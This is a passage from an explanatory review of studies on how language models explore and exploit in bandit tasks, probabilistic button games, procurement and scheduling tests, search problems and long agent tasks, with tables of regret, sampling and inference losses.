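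The film task uses ratings from 6,040 users. With 30 films, there are about 181,000 user-film combinations, and 200 rounds cover at most about 0.1% of them. Nearly every average would consist of a single rating, and a new user would have no ratings to average, so the player has to generalize from similar users.

LinUCB does this by fitting a linear model for each film $a$. For a user with features $x$, it computes

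$$x^{\top}\hat\theta_a+\alpha\sqrt{x^{\top}(D_a^{\top}D_a+\lambda I)^{-1}x}$$

The weights $\hat\theta_a$ come from the ratings the film has received, and $D_a$ holds the features of the users who gave them. The first term predicts this user's rating. The second is the exploration bonus, which is large if the user differs from everyone who has rated the film. A compact summary for LinUCB would have to contain a matrix of numbers. Nie and colleagues considered such a matrix too hard for a language model to interpret and did not test this kind of summary.

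Giving the models the two finished terms for each film instead raised Pro's win rate from 7.1% to 64.3% and Flash's from 0% to 46.4%. But LinUCB had already done the generalizing and calculated the uncertainty of each prediction, so the improvement shows that the models can use these numbers, not that they can explore when the best choice depends on the user.

*When Do We Need LLMs?* (Berdica, Acero and colleagues, 2026) tests the opposite division of work, in which the language model predicts each option's reward several times and ordinary code adds a bonus based on how much the predictions vary. This method did best when the rewards depended on the meaning of a text. When rewards were a simple linear function of numbers, LinUCB beat the methods that used a language model. Ordinary bandit algorithms that received the text as vectors of numbers also matched or beat language models. A language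 model's understanding of text can therefore be useful in a bandit even if code does all the exploring.

### Learning from UCB's play

Nie and colleagues also put five examples of UCB's play in the prompt, each with a history and UCB's next choice. When the histories were condensed into figures for each arm, the examples raised Flash's win rate in the ordinary bandits to 50.2%. Its best result without examples was 34.8%. With raw histories, the examples made almost no difference (27.5% against 27.7%).

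Pro did worse with examples. Its best rate fell from 60.0% to 56.4% in the ordinary bandits and from 64.3% to 25.0% with the films. The researchers suspect that the examples disrupted its step-by-step reasoning, but the film prompts they published forbid any explanation, so there should have been little written reasoning to disrupt.

Fine-tuning Flash to imitate UCB's recorded choices worked better. After training on raw histories from a hard 20-arm bandit, Flash reached 65.6% and scored higher than the untrained Pro. Training on an easy 5-arm bandit gave 54.5%. Training on condensed histories gave only 28.3%, less than Flash scored with a summary and no training. A good score after such training doesn't guarantee sound exploration. *When Greedy Wins* (2025) found that models trained to imitate UCB can outperform it and still give up on an arm too early.

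### Misleading names

*Semantic Bandits* (Austin, Suleman and Cheung, 2026) tested how much the names of the arms matter. Its bandit has three arms with average rewards of 75, 50 and 25, and lasts ten rounds. In the main version, each arm always gives exactly its average reward, so one pull reveals that reward. The prompt has a summarized history adapted from the one that worked for GPT-4.

The arms' names were random strings such as "f4tjo5", explicit ranks such as "Highest Reward", words of praise or disgust, or descriptions that call on general knowledge. In the helpful version, the best arm had the most attractive name, and in the misleading version, the researchers swapped the names of the best and worst arms. The three stories were a plain bandit, a farm with three fields, and a shop that recommends clothes for a given climate. Each model played ten games per condition.

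The table shows regret as a share of the maximum, so always choosing the worst arm gives a regret of 1. Trying each arm once and then staying with the best gives exactly 0.15, as does UCB. The ranges cover the different stories.

| Names | Qwen3-32B | OLMo-3.1 32B | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random strings | 0.15–0.16 | 0.29–0.47 | 0.15 |
| Ranks, helpful | 0.00–0.03 | 0.00–0.04 | 0.13–0.15 |
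| Ranks, misleading | 0.71–0.90 | 0.79–1.00 | 0.17–0.27 |
| Praise or disgust, helpful | 0.09–0.14 | 0.10–0.43 | 0.15 |
| Praise or disgust, misleading | 0.29–0.34 | 0.51–0.90 | 0.15 |
| Clothes for the climate, helpful | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Clothes for the climate, misleading | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.56 |

Qwen played almost perfectly when the arms had random strings as names. When the names were misleading ranks, it often never tried the best arm, and in the plain bandit it tried only 1.7 of the three arms on average. OLMo explored little even without misleading names. In the farm story with random strings as names, it tried 1.4 fields on average and did about as well as random choice.

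Gemini was much less affected, though the clothes misled it too. It also did worse with five arms than with three: misleading ranks in the plain bandit raised its regret from 0.27 to 0.60. The comparison between models isn't quite fair, since Austin and colleagues limited Qwen and OLMo to 150 tokens of reasoning but didn't limit Gemini. The results were broadly similar when they added noise to the rewards.

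A model can reasonably start with an arm called "Highest Reward", and if that arm's reward is 25 and the model has tried no others, the results give no evidence against the name. The high regret therefore shows how strongly the names influence the models' choices, but not that the models ignore rewards.

One of Gemini's games is better evidence that names can override rewards. The user wanted a shirt for a cold climate. Gemini had seen a reward of 25 for a flannel shirt and 50 for a T-shirt, but had never tried the tank top, which would have given a reward of 75. Gemini wrote that it needed to balance exploration and exploitation, but dismissed the tank top as unsuitable for the cold. It then chose the flannel shirt again, despite the lower reward, because flannel suits the climate.

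Meaningful names can help when there are many options. In *LLMs Are In-Context Bandit Reinforcement Learners*, Monea, Bosselut and colleagues (2024) had models sort messages into as many as 150 categories and told them only whether each answer was right. When the researchers replaced the category names with labels like "label5", Llama and Qwen models still improved over time but were less accurate. A small Gemini model struggled with such labels unless the prompt included one correct example of each.

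The sign of the reward also made a large difference. When Austin and colleagues changed the arms' average rewards to −25, −50 and −75, Qwen's regret with misleading ranks fell from 0.71–0.90 to 0.15–0.20, though the gaps between the arms stayed the same. In a separate test, they forced the first choice, set its reward to a value between −2 and 2, and checked whether the model switched arms. Qwen and OLMo switched far more often after negative rewards, but the size of the reward had no clear effect.

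The researchers suggest that models compare rewards with a scale learned from their training data. But a greedy rule that counts untried arms as 0 would also explore more after losses, because it would stay with an arm that returns 25 and leave one that returns −75 to try the next. More exploration after losses therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a model is exploring to gain information.

Warning Qwen that names may be misleading somewhat reduced its regret with misleading ranks, to 0.36–0.78, and adding "Make sure to explore" reduced it to 0.19–0.25. With helpful ranks, the two instructions together raised its regret from nearly zero to 0.17–0.21, because it now tried the other arms. Gemini already tried every arm when the names were random strings, so the instructions only raised its regret slightly. How much exploration is worthwhile depends on the situation, and whoever writes an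 instruction to explore is making that decision for the model.

### Did the prompt reveal an ability or supply the algorithm?

Krishnamurthy and colleagues interpret their one success in two ways. The positive interpretation is that GPT-4 can explore when given a suitable prompt. The negative one is that the success depended heavily on a summary of the history computed outside the model, so it may not carry over to harder tasks.

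Results on the film task favour the negative interpretation, because even a model trained on the task depended heavily on calculations done by outside code. After fine-tuning on examples that included LinUCB's quantities, Flash had a win rate of 89.3% when the prompt provided those quantities and 28.6% when it did not.

The evidence from ordinary bandits is more mixed. Gemma, a small model, did not do well with the prompt. With the same summary and random strings as names, Qwen3-8B tried only 1.6 of three arms, while the 14B version tried all three. The prompt therefore does not supply everything a player needs, and the larger models have some ability that the smaller ones lack, even if it is only the ability to use a summary.

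A summary can also help when there is nothing to calculate. In the bandit with fixed rewards, an arm's average equals any single reward from it. Qwen3-32B still did better with a summary than with a full list when the names were random strings. Regret fell from 0.23 to 0.16 in the plain bandit and from 0.38 to 0.15 in the farm story, and the model tried all three arms instead of about two. One possible reason is that the summary has a line for every arm, including those with zero pulls, which makes untried arms hard to miss. The summary would then serve as a reminder, which fits the positive reading better. With only ten games per condition, this evidence is tentative.

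A few further comparisons could separate the two readings more cleanly:

- **Let the model write the summary.** One call condenses the raw list and a second call chooses from the result. If play is as good as with the code's summary, the model can do this part of the work itself.
- **Sort the list by arm without calculating anything.** This separates the benefit of a clearer layout from the benefit of finished averages.
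- **Attach UCB's bonuses to the wrong arms.** A model that follows them is carrying out the prompt's algorithm. A model that goes by the counts is judging for itself how much it knows about each arm.
- **Change the number of choices left, as the horizon task does.** A model that merely obeys "explore" carries on even when only one choice remains.

Loya and colleagues tested their explore hint on the horizon task and reported regret, but not how often the model picked the less familiar machine.

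## Does step-by-step reasoning make models explore?

Step-by-step reasoning makes models much better at drawing conclusions from results they have seen, but it has a smaller and less reliable effect on which options they try. In the 2024 study, asking GPT-4 to reason did not by itself stop it from getting stuck, but that model had no special training in reasoning. More recent studies use models with such training and vary how much they reason.

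A bandit score depends on how well the player chooses which arms to sample and how well it infers from the samples which arm is best. A model that ends a game on the wrong arm may never have tried the best one, or it may have tried it ten times and miscounted the rewards. The regret can be the same in both cases, but better counting would help only in the second.

### A game that separates sampling from inference

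Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, built a game in which button presses provide information but earn no points. There are four buttons, and each press shows red or green. One button shows red 90% of the time and the other three show red 50% of the time. The player knows these numbers but not which button is the biased one. After 2 to 15 presses, the player names the button it believes is biased, winning 100 points if right and losing 100 if wrong. Up to three buttons are unavailable in any round, so the player can't always press the one it wants.

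An ideal player keeps a probability for each button $k$ and updates it after every press with Bayes' rule:

$$p_t(k)=\frac{p_{t-1}(k)\,L_t(k)}{\sum_j p_{t-1}(j)\,L_t(j)}$$

Here $L_t(k)$ is the probability of the colour the player just saw if $k$ is the biased button. For the button the player pressed, $L_t(k)$ is 0.9 after red and 0.1 after green. For every other button, $L_t(k)$ is 0.5, because the pressed button would then be an ordinary one.

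Each of the four buttons starts with a probability of 0.25. If the player presses A and sees red, A's probability rises to 0.225 / (0.225 + 3 × 0.125) = 0.375. A second red raises it to 0.52. If the third press of A gives green, A falls to 0.18 and each of the others rises to 0.27. It takes three reds to make up for one green.

The researchers computed the best possible strategy by working backwards through all 490,314 possible game records. The strategy is to always press the available button that is most likely to be biased, then name the most likely button at the end. It wins 41.7% of games with 2 presses and 83.4% of games with 15, and averages 67.8% across all lengths, compared with 25% for guessing.

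Good sampling in this game therefore differs from exploration in a bandit. The ideal player keeps pressing its favourite button until a green counts against it, rather than seeking out the button it knows least about. A model can sample badly here by spreading its presses too evenly, whereas GPT-4 usually failed in the bandit by neglecting some buttons.

### What extended reasoning improved

Forty-six people completed 100 games each, and every model played at least 1,400 games in each condition. Eight reasoning models played at both low and high effort, a setting that controls how much they reason before each answer. The newest models, such as OpenAI's GPT-5, date from 2025.

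To separate the two skills, Guiomar and colleagues ask how often a perfect reasoner would have won with the player's own samples. The gap between that figure and the ideal player's success is the sampling loss. The gap between that figure and the player's actual success is the inference loss. In percentage points:

| Player | Sampling loss, low effort | Sampling loss, high effort | Inference loss, low effort | Inference loss, high effort |
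|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of eight models | about 8 | 5.1 | about 14 | 2.9 |
| GPT-5 | 7.3 | 6.4 | 15.6 | 1.9 |
| GPT-5 mini | 7.9 | 4.1 | 11.4 | 1.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7.4 | 4.6 | 22.8 | 2.2 |
| Grok 3 mini | 6.2 | 4.5 | 1.7 | 2.0 |

People lost 1.5 points through sampling and 5.8 through inference, and won about 61% of their games. The best models won about as often, but they inferred better than people and sampled worse. On average, high effort cut models' inference loss by 10.9 points and their sampling loss by 3.0.

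Reasoning helped inference more than sampling, but the difference looks too large in raw points because poor sampling loses few points in this game. At low effort, GPT-5 chose its samples almost independently of the evidence and lost only 7.3 points by doing so, while poor inference can lose more than 30. High effort removed nearly 80% of the inference loss and more than a third of the sampling loss (own calculation).

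Every model had a higher sampling loss than people in every condition. The difference was statistically significant in all but one, Gemini 2.5 Pro at high effort, which lost 2.8 points. Part of the gap may come from the interface, which didn't let people choose an unavailable button, whereas a model could name one and waste the round. But even among valid presses, people followed the ideal sampling rule more closely than models did, especially when the most likely button was unavailable.

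The amount of reasoning doesn't explain why inference gained more. At high reasoning effort, OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-20b wrote roughly 8,000 to 12,000 tokens before each sample but only 2,000 to 5,000 before its final answer.

In one of its games, the model identified the biased button at high reasoning effort but not at low effort. After 15 rounds, button C had given five reds and two greens, A three reds and one green, and B and D one of each. The biased button was A. Bayes' rule gives A a 44% probability of being the biased one and C 29% (own calculation). At low effort, the model wrote only that C had been red twice, and it answered C. At high effort, it listed every round, counted the colours for each button and answered A.

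The model compared the share of reds, 75% for A and 71% for C, and still did not use Bayes' rule. Its method would rank a button with one red in one press above a button with nine reds in ten, although the second is about 22 times as likely to be the biased one. The model got the right answer mainly by reading its record carefully.

*Should You Use Your Large Language Model to Explore or Exploit?* also finds reasoning models most promising for exploiting what is already known, though they are often too slow or expensive to use. The benefit depends on how well a model infers without reasoning, and Grok 3 mini already inferred so well that it had almost no room to improve. *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), which tests newer models, reports that reasoning sharply reduced GPT-5.5's errors in one version of a synthetic probability task but barely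 changed those of Claude Sonnet 4.6.

### "Base" does not mean pretrained here

Guiomar and colleagues sort their models into three groups: "Reasoning", "CoT" (models that wrote out some reasoning without being asked to) and "Base" (models that had to answer with a single token). Most of the Base models are chat models, such as Llama 3.1 405B Instruct, so their poor results are not evidence about models trained only on prediction. The paper's tables also use "base" for reasoning models at low effort.

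A comparison across 19 open models also can't separate the effect of training from the effect of room to reason. The group a model belongs to explains 86% of the variation in success, while its size explains 9%. The researchers attribute the differences between groups to training, but the groups also differ in how much the models could write before answering.

### A look inside gpt-oss-20b

The researchers also checked whether the model's internal activity follows its changing choices. In 50 games at each effort level, they recorded the numbers computed by each of gpt-oss-20b's 24 layers and averaged them over the last five tokens of reasoning in every round. For each effort level, they then trained a probe, a simple formula that predicts the model's choice from these averages. The probes worked well at the level they were trained on (R² above 0.8, where 1 is perfect) but failed at the other,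 so the model seems to represent its choices differently at the two levels.

In the game described above, the evidence favoured C at first and A from round 11. At high effort, the model's internal activity began to move away from the pattern typical of choosing C in round 12, and settled on the pattern for A from round 14. At low effort, it stayed near the pattern for C until the end of the game.

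This is weak evidence that the model tracks probabilities internally. By the last tokens of its reasoning, the model has often already written the letter it will choose, so the choice should be predictable from those tokens. The switch from C to A is also only one example, and the researchers did not alter the model's activity to see whether the choice would change.

### People and models on fixed and changing bandits

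*Comparing Exploration—Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares models with people on the same two real bandits, in which every sample also earns a reward. The human data came from existing records.

The first bandit has two arms with fixed average rewards and lasts ten rounds. Forty-five people played it 20 times each, and each model played it 300 times per condition. The second has four arms whose averages drift up and down over 300 rounds, so an arm that was poor early on may later become the best. Thirty-one people played it once each, and each model played it 15 times per condition.

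To vary reasoning, the researchers told three ordinary chat models either to answer without explanation or to "think out loud". For two reasoning models, OpenAI's o3-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, they kept the prompt the same and changed the reasoning setting. DeepSeek-R1 always reasons, so it has no condition without reasoning for comparison. Every prompt lists all past rounds. Every prompt also opens by telling the model that it is "a real human agent", which may itself make the models play more like people.

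To estimate how each player explores, Zhang and colleagues fit a formula to its choices:

$$P(a_t=k)=\frac{\exp\{\beta[Q_k+\varphi S_k+\rho\,\mathbf{1}(a_{t-1}=k)]\}}{\sum_i\exp\{\beta[Q_i+\varphi S_i+\rho\,\mathbf{1}(a_{t-1}=i)]\}}$$

$Q_k$ is the reward that an ideal learner would expect from arm $k$ at that point, and $S_k$ is how uncertain the learner would be about it. The fit gives values of $\beta$, $\varphi$ and $\rho$ for each kind of player. A low $\beta$ means noisy choices, or random exploration. A positive $\varphi$ means that the player favours arms it is unsure of, which is directed exploration. $\rho$ measures the tendency to repeat the last choice.

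Suppose arm A has an expected reward of 8 and an uncertainty of 1, while arm B has an expected reward of 6 and an uncertainty of 3. With the values estimated for people in the two-armed game ($\beta=0.44$, $\varphi=1.08$) and no habit of repeating choices, a player picks B 52% of the time. If $\varphi$ were zero, the player would pick B only 29% of the time (own calculation).

In the table, arrows lead from less reasoning to more.

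| Player | Directed exploration ($\varphi$), two arms | Regret, two arms | $\varphi$, four changing arms | Regret, four changing arms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1.1 | 11.3 | 0.9 | 1,509 |
| UCB | 1.4 | 14.7 | −10.0 | 2,308 |
| GPT-4o mini | −0.3 → 0.1 | 13.5 → 12.7 | −8.0 → −10.5 | 3,599 → 2,473 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −0.1 → 1.7 | 11.0 → 15.7 | −6.1 → −2.8 | 3,686 → 1,504 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | −0.2 → 2.6 | 10.9 → 16.6 | −4.4 → −3.5 | 3,089 → 1,678 |
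| o3-mini | 1.2 → 2.6 | 11.9 → 14.1 | −6.6 → −4.2 | 3,064 → 1,804 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.4 → 1.1 | 19.7 → 15.7 | −4.2 → −2.9 | 2,551 → 1,551 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.6 | 14.0 | −2.5 | 1,532 |

In the two-armed bandit task, reasoning increased directed exploration in all five models and made their choices less random. Without reasoning, the three chat models showed almost no directed exploration, as was true of GPT-3 in the horizon task. Zhang and colleagues describe the change as a shift toward human behaviour. That description fits Gemini 2.5 Flash, but o3-mini at high effort and DeepSeek-R1 explored far more than people did.

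The extra exploration usually did not reduce regret, which clearly rose with more reasoning in three of the five models and clearly fell only in Gemini 2.5 Flash. In this game, pulling each arm once shows which is better about 90% of the time (own calculation), and ten rounds leave little time to benefit from checking again. When the researchers extended the game to 300 rounds, the models that reasoned most had about as little regret as UCB.

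With four arms whose average rewards changed over time, reasoning lowered every model's regret, and three models had regret close to people's. Fifteen games are too few to rank those three. They also beat UCB, but UCB is a weak baseline here because it assumes that the averages stay fixed.

The estimates of directed exploration in this game are harder to interpret. All the models have negative values, and the researchers conclude that the models fail to explore effectively. But UCB also has a negative value, −10.0, even though it adds a bonus for uncertainty. This is probably because an arm's average can drift while it isn't being pulled, which increases the ideal learner's uncertainty about neglected arms. UCB ignores this drift and rarely returns to those arms, so the formula makes it appear to avoid uncertainty.

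The models may have made the same mistake. Their prompt describes machines that "provide uncertain rewards over time" but doesn't mention that the average rewards change. Like UCB, the models committed most strongly to their favourite arm around round 50 and adjusted later, while people kept a steadier balance. The models did recheck neglected arms too rarely, but perhaps because they hadn't inferred that the averages were changing.

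Even for fixed arms, different measures of exploration give different results. By the first formula, o3-mini shows more directed exploration than people, but by a second, which estimates how quickly a player's exploration fades, it explores too little. Lower regret is therefore stronger evidence that reasoning helps than any single estimate of how the models explore.

### The newest models

Austin and colleagues reported the most recent bandit results for a reasoning model from a major developer in August 2026. With thinking on, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite matched UCB when the arms had random strings as names, though one pull of each arm is enough in that game. All three models in the study reasoned before answering, so we can't tell how much the reasoning contributed.

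Reasoning about exploration also doesn't guarantee exploration. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) uses a second language model to rate how strongly each of a model's reasoning texts expresses an intention to explore, then compares the ratings with what the first model tries. The ratings didn't correlate with two of the three measures of exploration and correlated only weakly with the third. When the models had a tool that estimated uncertainty, all three correlations became positive. The mismatch without the tool resembles the "knowing-doing gap" described in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, in which a model works out the right strategy but doesn't follow it.

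Karim and Keon (2026), in *Explore or Confirm?*, tested newer and larger models on a related problem, a simulated laboratory search. The model has 60 noisy measurements to find a good candidate among 160,000, and can use each one to test a new candidate or re-test an old one. It then names its pick. As in the button game, the researchers distinguish what the model loses by never measuring the better candidates from what it loses by picking the wrong one among those it measured.

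Anthropic's Opus 4.7 used 75% of its measurements on re-tests in the artificial version of the task, while simple scripted strategies used 24% to 38%. It chose almost perfectly among the candidates it had measured, but it had measured too few good ones. It also re-tested at least half the time when the readings had no noise, where repeating a measurement adds no information, so caution about noise can't fully explain the re-testing. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol re-tested 44% of the time and lost about as much by missing better candidates. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro re-tested only 14% of the time and often picked a candidate because of a single lucky reading.

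A summary of past readings barely changed how often Opus 4.7 and two older models re-tested candidates, but a list of untried candidates made all three re-test less often. This fits the suggestion that summaries help in bandit tasks partly by reminding the model which arms it hasn't tried.

Karim and Keon ran these models with reasoning off or at its lowest setting, so their results show that newer models can still divide their samples badly, but not whether more reasoning would fix this. None of these studies tests GPT-6.1 Sol, Opus 4.7 or Gemini 3.1 Pro on an ordinary bandit at high reasoning effort, and the results for GPT-5 or o3-mini may not hold for them.

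## Do the failures carry over to optimization and multi-step tasks?

The failures partly carry over. In larger tasks, models still tend to settle on an early find and neglect untried options. They also fail for reasons that can't show up in a five-button bandit, and they sometimes do well with hardly any exploration because they already know which actions are sensible.

In a bandit with five buttons and 100 rounds, a player can try each button once and still have 95 rounds left. Larger tasks can have millions of possible actions, so the player has to decide which ones are worth considering. Actions can also change what is possible later, as when a wrong turn leads into a dead end. The actions usually mean something too, which helps the player guess what to try first, as when a cook who wants a sweeter sauce tries sugar before mustard.

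### Choosing well from a finished record

In *Should You Use Your Large Language Model to Explore or Exploit?*, Keegan Harris and Aleksandrs Slivkins test exploitation and exploration separately. In the exploitation test, the model chooses the best action from a finished history. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 struggled with this even with five buttons, but GPT-5 mini was right every time.

In the harder version, the best button depends on numbers on a screen. For numbers $z$, the average reward of button $a$ is

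$$\mu(z,a)=\langle z,\theta_a\rangle+\gamma_a$$

The model is not given the weights $\theta_a$ or the constant $\gamma_a$, and every reward includes random noise. The history lists the reward of every button in every round, so the model has no need to explore. The baseline uses linear regression to estimate the weights from the history. Since the rewards are linear, hardly any method could do better.

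With two buttons and two numbers, GPT-5 models did better than GPT-4 models of similar size. When GPT-4 could run Python code, it improved enough to overtake GPT-5.2, but the experiment then took over six hours and cost about $70, instead of taking a few minutes and costing a few dollars.

The researchers also tried shortening the history. They kept only the past rounds most similar to the current one, averaged the rewards over groups of similar rounds, or combined the two methods. They tested this with two buttons and 4,000 rounds, far more than fit in GPT-4's prompt, and the model chose correctly in about 80% to 90% of cases. Asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered this to 60% to 85%. With five buttons and five numbers, GPT-4o reached only about 60% with the combined method, well below the regression. With averaging alone, its accuracy was close to chance.

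The regression clearly beat every language model, including GPT-5.2, even when the task was in words. In this text version, the model reads about items in a room and picks an action, such as eating the food or leaving, and the rewards are no longer linear. The regression was right only about 70% of the time. GPT-4o with Python did worst. Harris and Slivkins suggest that the model faces the same statistical problem as before because the rewards are still numbers.

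### Proposing what to try

To test exploration, Harris and Slivkins ask a model for a short list of candidates from a huge set of options. They then run UCB on a 1,000-round bandit with only those candidates as arms.

One task has 1,682 films and uses a single user's ratings as rewards. Lists of ten candidate films from two small models, Mistral-7B and Qwen-2.5, earned totals of 735 and 672, compared with 570 for ten random films. Lists of 19 candidates from the same models earned 675 and 678, compared with 617 for one random film from each genre.

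In a second task, GPT-4o suggests titles for a research paper based on its abstract. Another model measures how similar in meaning each suggestion is to the real title, and that similarity is the reward. GPT-4o did better with the abstract than with only the paper's research field. In a third task, models answer open-ended questions, and the reward is the similarity to a contrarian answer they haven't seen. The models scored about 0.5 to 0.6, while a random baseline scored below 0.1.

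Almost any answer on the right topic would beat the baseline in that last comparison, which picks random points in a space with 384 dimensions. In such a space, the similarity between two random directions is typically within about 0.05 of zero (own calculation).

The models make their suggestions before any rewards come in, so they rely on what they already know about films, papers and common opinions. UCB does all the learning from results. In the five research fields listed in the main results, a single suggested title scored between 0.63 and 0.81, and having five to choose from added only about 0.05 on average (own calculation). Language models are therefore useful for narrowing down the options, but bandits test a different skill.

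### Procurement and scheduling

*EconEvals* (Fish, Shephard and colleagues, 2026) tests how well models learn from feedback over 100 attempts. In the procurement task, the model must choose from a menu of product bundles to equip as many workers as possible within a budget. It is given the prices but not how effective each product is. After each purchase plan, the only feedback is the number of workers the plan supports. The model's score is the number of workers supported by its best plan, as a percentage of the maximum possible.

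In the scheduling task, the model assigns workers to jobs without knowing who prefers what. The feedback gives examples of a worker and a job that would each prefer the other to their current match. The score depends on how many such pairs remain in the final assignment. A score of 100 means that no such pairs remain, and 0 is the average score of a random assignment.

These are the scores at the hardest level, averaged over 12 versions of each task:

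| Player | Procurement | Scheduling |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.0 | 3.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 33.6 | 10.9 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 35.5 | 16.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.0 | 45.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54.6 | 36.3 |
| o4-mini | 60.9 | 19.8 |
| GPT-5 | 75.6 | 90.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 99.6 | 86.1 |
| Simple rule | – | 76.0 |

The simple rule picks one of the reported pairs at random and matches them. It keeps no record of earlier feedback, yet it beat six of the eight models. Models that kept proposing assignments with problems that earlier feedback had identified tended to score worse. Their main difficulty was using the feedback they had already received.

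Fish and colleagues measure exploration in procurement by the share of a model's purchase plans that are unique, counting only the plans up to the first optimal one. Newer reasoning models had higher exploration rates at the two harder levels. Across both tasks and all three levels, the correlation between exploration and scores was modest and not statistically significant in four of six cases, though a moderate link would be easy to miss with so few models.

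The exploration rate is also a crude measure. A player who submits random plans would score close to 100%, and changing one item counts as much as trying a completely different plan. Procurement takes a lot of arithmetic, too. Reasoning models more often stayed within the budget and used more of it, which probably explains part of their lead.

A model might explore too little because it doesn't know how many attempts it has, or that only its best plan counts. The researchers tested this with Gemini 1.5 Pro, whose prompt already told it to explore thoroughly:

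| Prompt | Exploration rate (easy / medium / hard) | Score (easy / medium / hard) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 27% / 46% / 35% | 62.3 / 37.9 / 35.5 |
| States the 100 attempts | 23% / 26% / 41% | 47.3 / 20.3 / 18.6 |
| Also states that the best plan counts | 28% / 29% / 52% | 50.3 / 20.4 / 11.1 |

Neither addition consistently raised exploration, so a misunderstanding about the rules can't fully explain this model's behaviour. At the hardest level, exploration went up but the score went down. The drop wasn't statistically significant, but there is no sign that the extra exploration helped.

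### Knowing which combinations make sense

*Large Language Models Think Too Fast To Explore Effectively* (Pan, Xie and Wilson, 2025) uses the video game Little Alchemy 2. The player starts with water, fire, earth and air, and combines two elements at a time to discover new ones. There are 720 elements, and only 3,452 of the 259,560 possible combinations work, so random attempts soon become unproductive.

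Each model had 500 attempts per game. The two Llama 3.1 models found 9 and 25 elements, GPT-4o found 35, DeepSeek-R1 found 85 and o1 found 177. The 29,493 people found an average of 42, but they averaged about 159 attempts each (own calculation), so the comparison probably favours the models.

To find out how players choose, Pan and colleagues relate their choices to two quantities. One is the uncertainty about an element $e$ that the player has used $t_e$ times in $T$ attempts:

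$$U_e=\sqrt{\frac{\log T}{t_e+1}}$$

This is close to UCB's bonus. The other is "empowerment", an estimate of how many further discoveries an element will make possible. For example, "human" leads to 83 new elements and "alien" to only one.

People's choices reflected both quantities, while those of GPT-4o and the Llama models mostly reflected uncertainty. This is nearly the reverse of the usual bandit failure, in which a model neglects the options it knows least about. These models tried unfamiliar things but were bad at judging which ones would be useful. Raising the temperature made them repeat fewer failed combinations, but most of the new combinations failed too.

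In the larger Llama model, the correlation between internal activity and uncertainty peaked in layer 2, while the correlation with the coming choice peaked in layer 1 and the correlation with empowerment in layer 72. The researchers conclude that the model decides "too fast", before it has considered empowerment. I would treat this conclusion cautiously, because the layer 1 correlation may come from the names of the elements in the prompt, before the model has made any decision.

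o1's high score is also hard to interpret. It may have reasoned well about which elements belong together, but recipes for the game are easy to find on the web, and o1 may have learned some of them in training.

### Searches where knowledge doesn't help

Abstract searches remove most of this advantage. JafariRaviz, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to Explore*, built three such searches with traps that reward early commitment. In one, the model looks for the highest point of a hidden curve with one tall, narrow peak and seven low hills. In another, it searches a tree and can only visit neighbours of places it has already visited. Some branches offer good rewards early and then level off, while others start badly and end much higher.

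With 48 queries, GPT-5 at its lowest reasoning setting reached 72% of the maximum on the curve and 63% in the tree, while simple programs reached 97% and 96%. The program for the curve searches broadly, then refines its best find. The program for the tree picks each place at random, favouring those reached from a high-reward place. The programs had some advantage because the people who designed the traps also chose the programs' settings. More reasoning didn't reliably help, and it lowered GPT-5 mini's result on the curve from 77% to 58%.

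Splitting the 48 queries into four separate games and keeping the best result raised GPT-5's score in the tree from 63% to 94%. A single game could have included the same queries, so the record of its earlier queries seems to have kept the model on the branch it had started. Regular summaries helped a small Qwen model, but on the curve they also listed the gaps it hadn't searched, the same kind of reminder that helped in the laboratory search by Karim and Keon.

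That study also has a version based on a real protein, with names scrambled to keep models from using memorized information. Given 60 measurements, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1 tested an average of only 3.9 and 2.4 different candidates, respectively. Their final picks scored 1.12 and 0.84, on a scale where the best candidate scores 8.76. A scripted rule that tries small changes to its best candidate so far reached 6.09.

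GPT-6.1 Sol reached 6.36, about the same as the rule, so not every current model fails here. But reasoning doesn't always prevent the failure, since Opus 4.7 and Gemini 2.5 Flash still used most of their measurements to re-test old candidates with reasoning switched on.

### Long tasks

Settling too early is also common in long agent tasks. *OdysseyArena* (2026) analyses 47 failed runs by Gemini 3 Pro Preview, the model that was nearly perfect at procurement. In 38, the model committed to a poor strategy without testing alternatives systematically. In 27, it had found the relevant information but didn't use it later, and in 13 it kept repeating invalid actions. A run can have several of these problems, so the counts don't show how many runs would have succeeded with better exploration.

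*Learn2Play Bench* (2026) reports something similar for unfamiliar games. Agents more often reused strategies that had worked before, while people varied theirs. The best human player beat every agent, though the single best person is a high bar for comparison.

*Look Before You Leap* (2026) measures exploration separately from task performance. It gives agents 100 steps to explore before they receive a task, counts how many important places, objects and states they find, and then has the same small model carry out the task each time. The agents found only a small share of what was counted, and poor exploration sometimes led to worse task performance than no exploration.

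Other failures have little to do with exploration. *Exploration with Foundation Models* had GPT-4o play seven Atari games from screenshots, without training. In Freeway, GPT-4o identified that it had to move up across a road and scored 21 points, compared with 8 for a standard reinforcement learning agent after 250,000 steps of training and about 30 for people. So knowledge replaced a lot of trial and error in that game. In Montezuma's Revenge, GPT-4o identified that it had to fetch a key but couldn't time its movements, and scored 0, compared with 4,753 for people.

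### How far bandit results predict behaviour

*Exploration with Foundation Models* comes closest to a direct comparison, because it runs the same four models on bandits and on a 5 × 5 grid. The bandit prompt had two versions, one with the instruction to maximize reward by "pulling" the best arm and the other by "finding out" which arm is best. With the second version, GPT-4 had the lowest regret of the four models and was competitive with UCB on two-armed bandits whose reward probabilities differed by at least 0.4.

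On the grid, the models easily reached a goal whose position they knew. When the goal was hidden, they often returned to squares they had already searched. Instructions to use the list of visited squares helped but didn't solve the problem. Each setting had only five runs, but the results suggest that good play on an easy bandit doesn't carry over even to a search of 25 squares.

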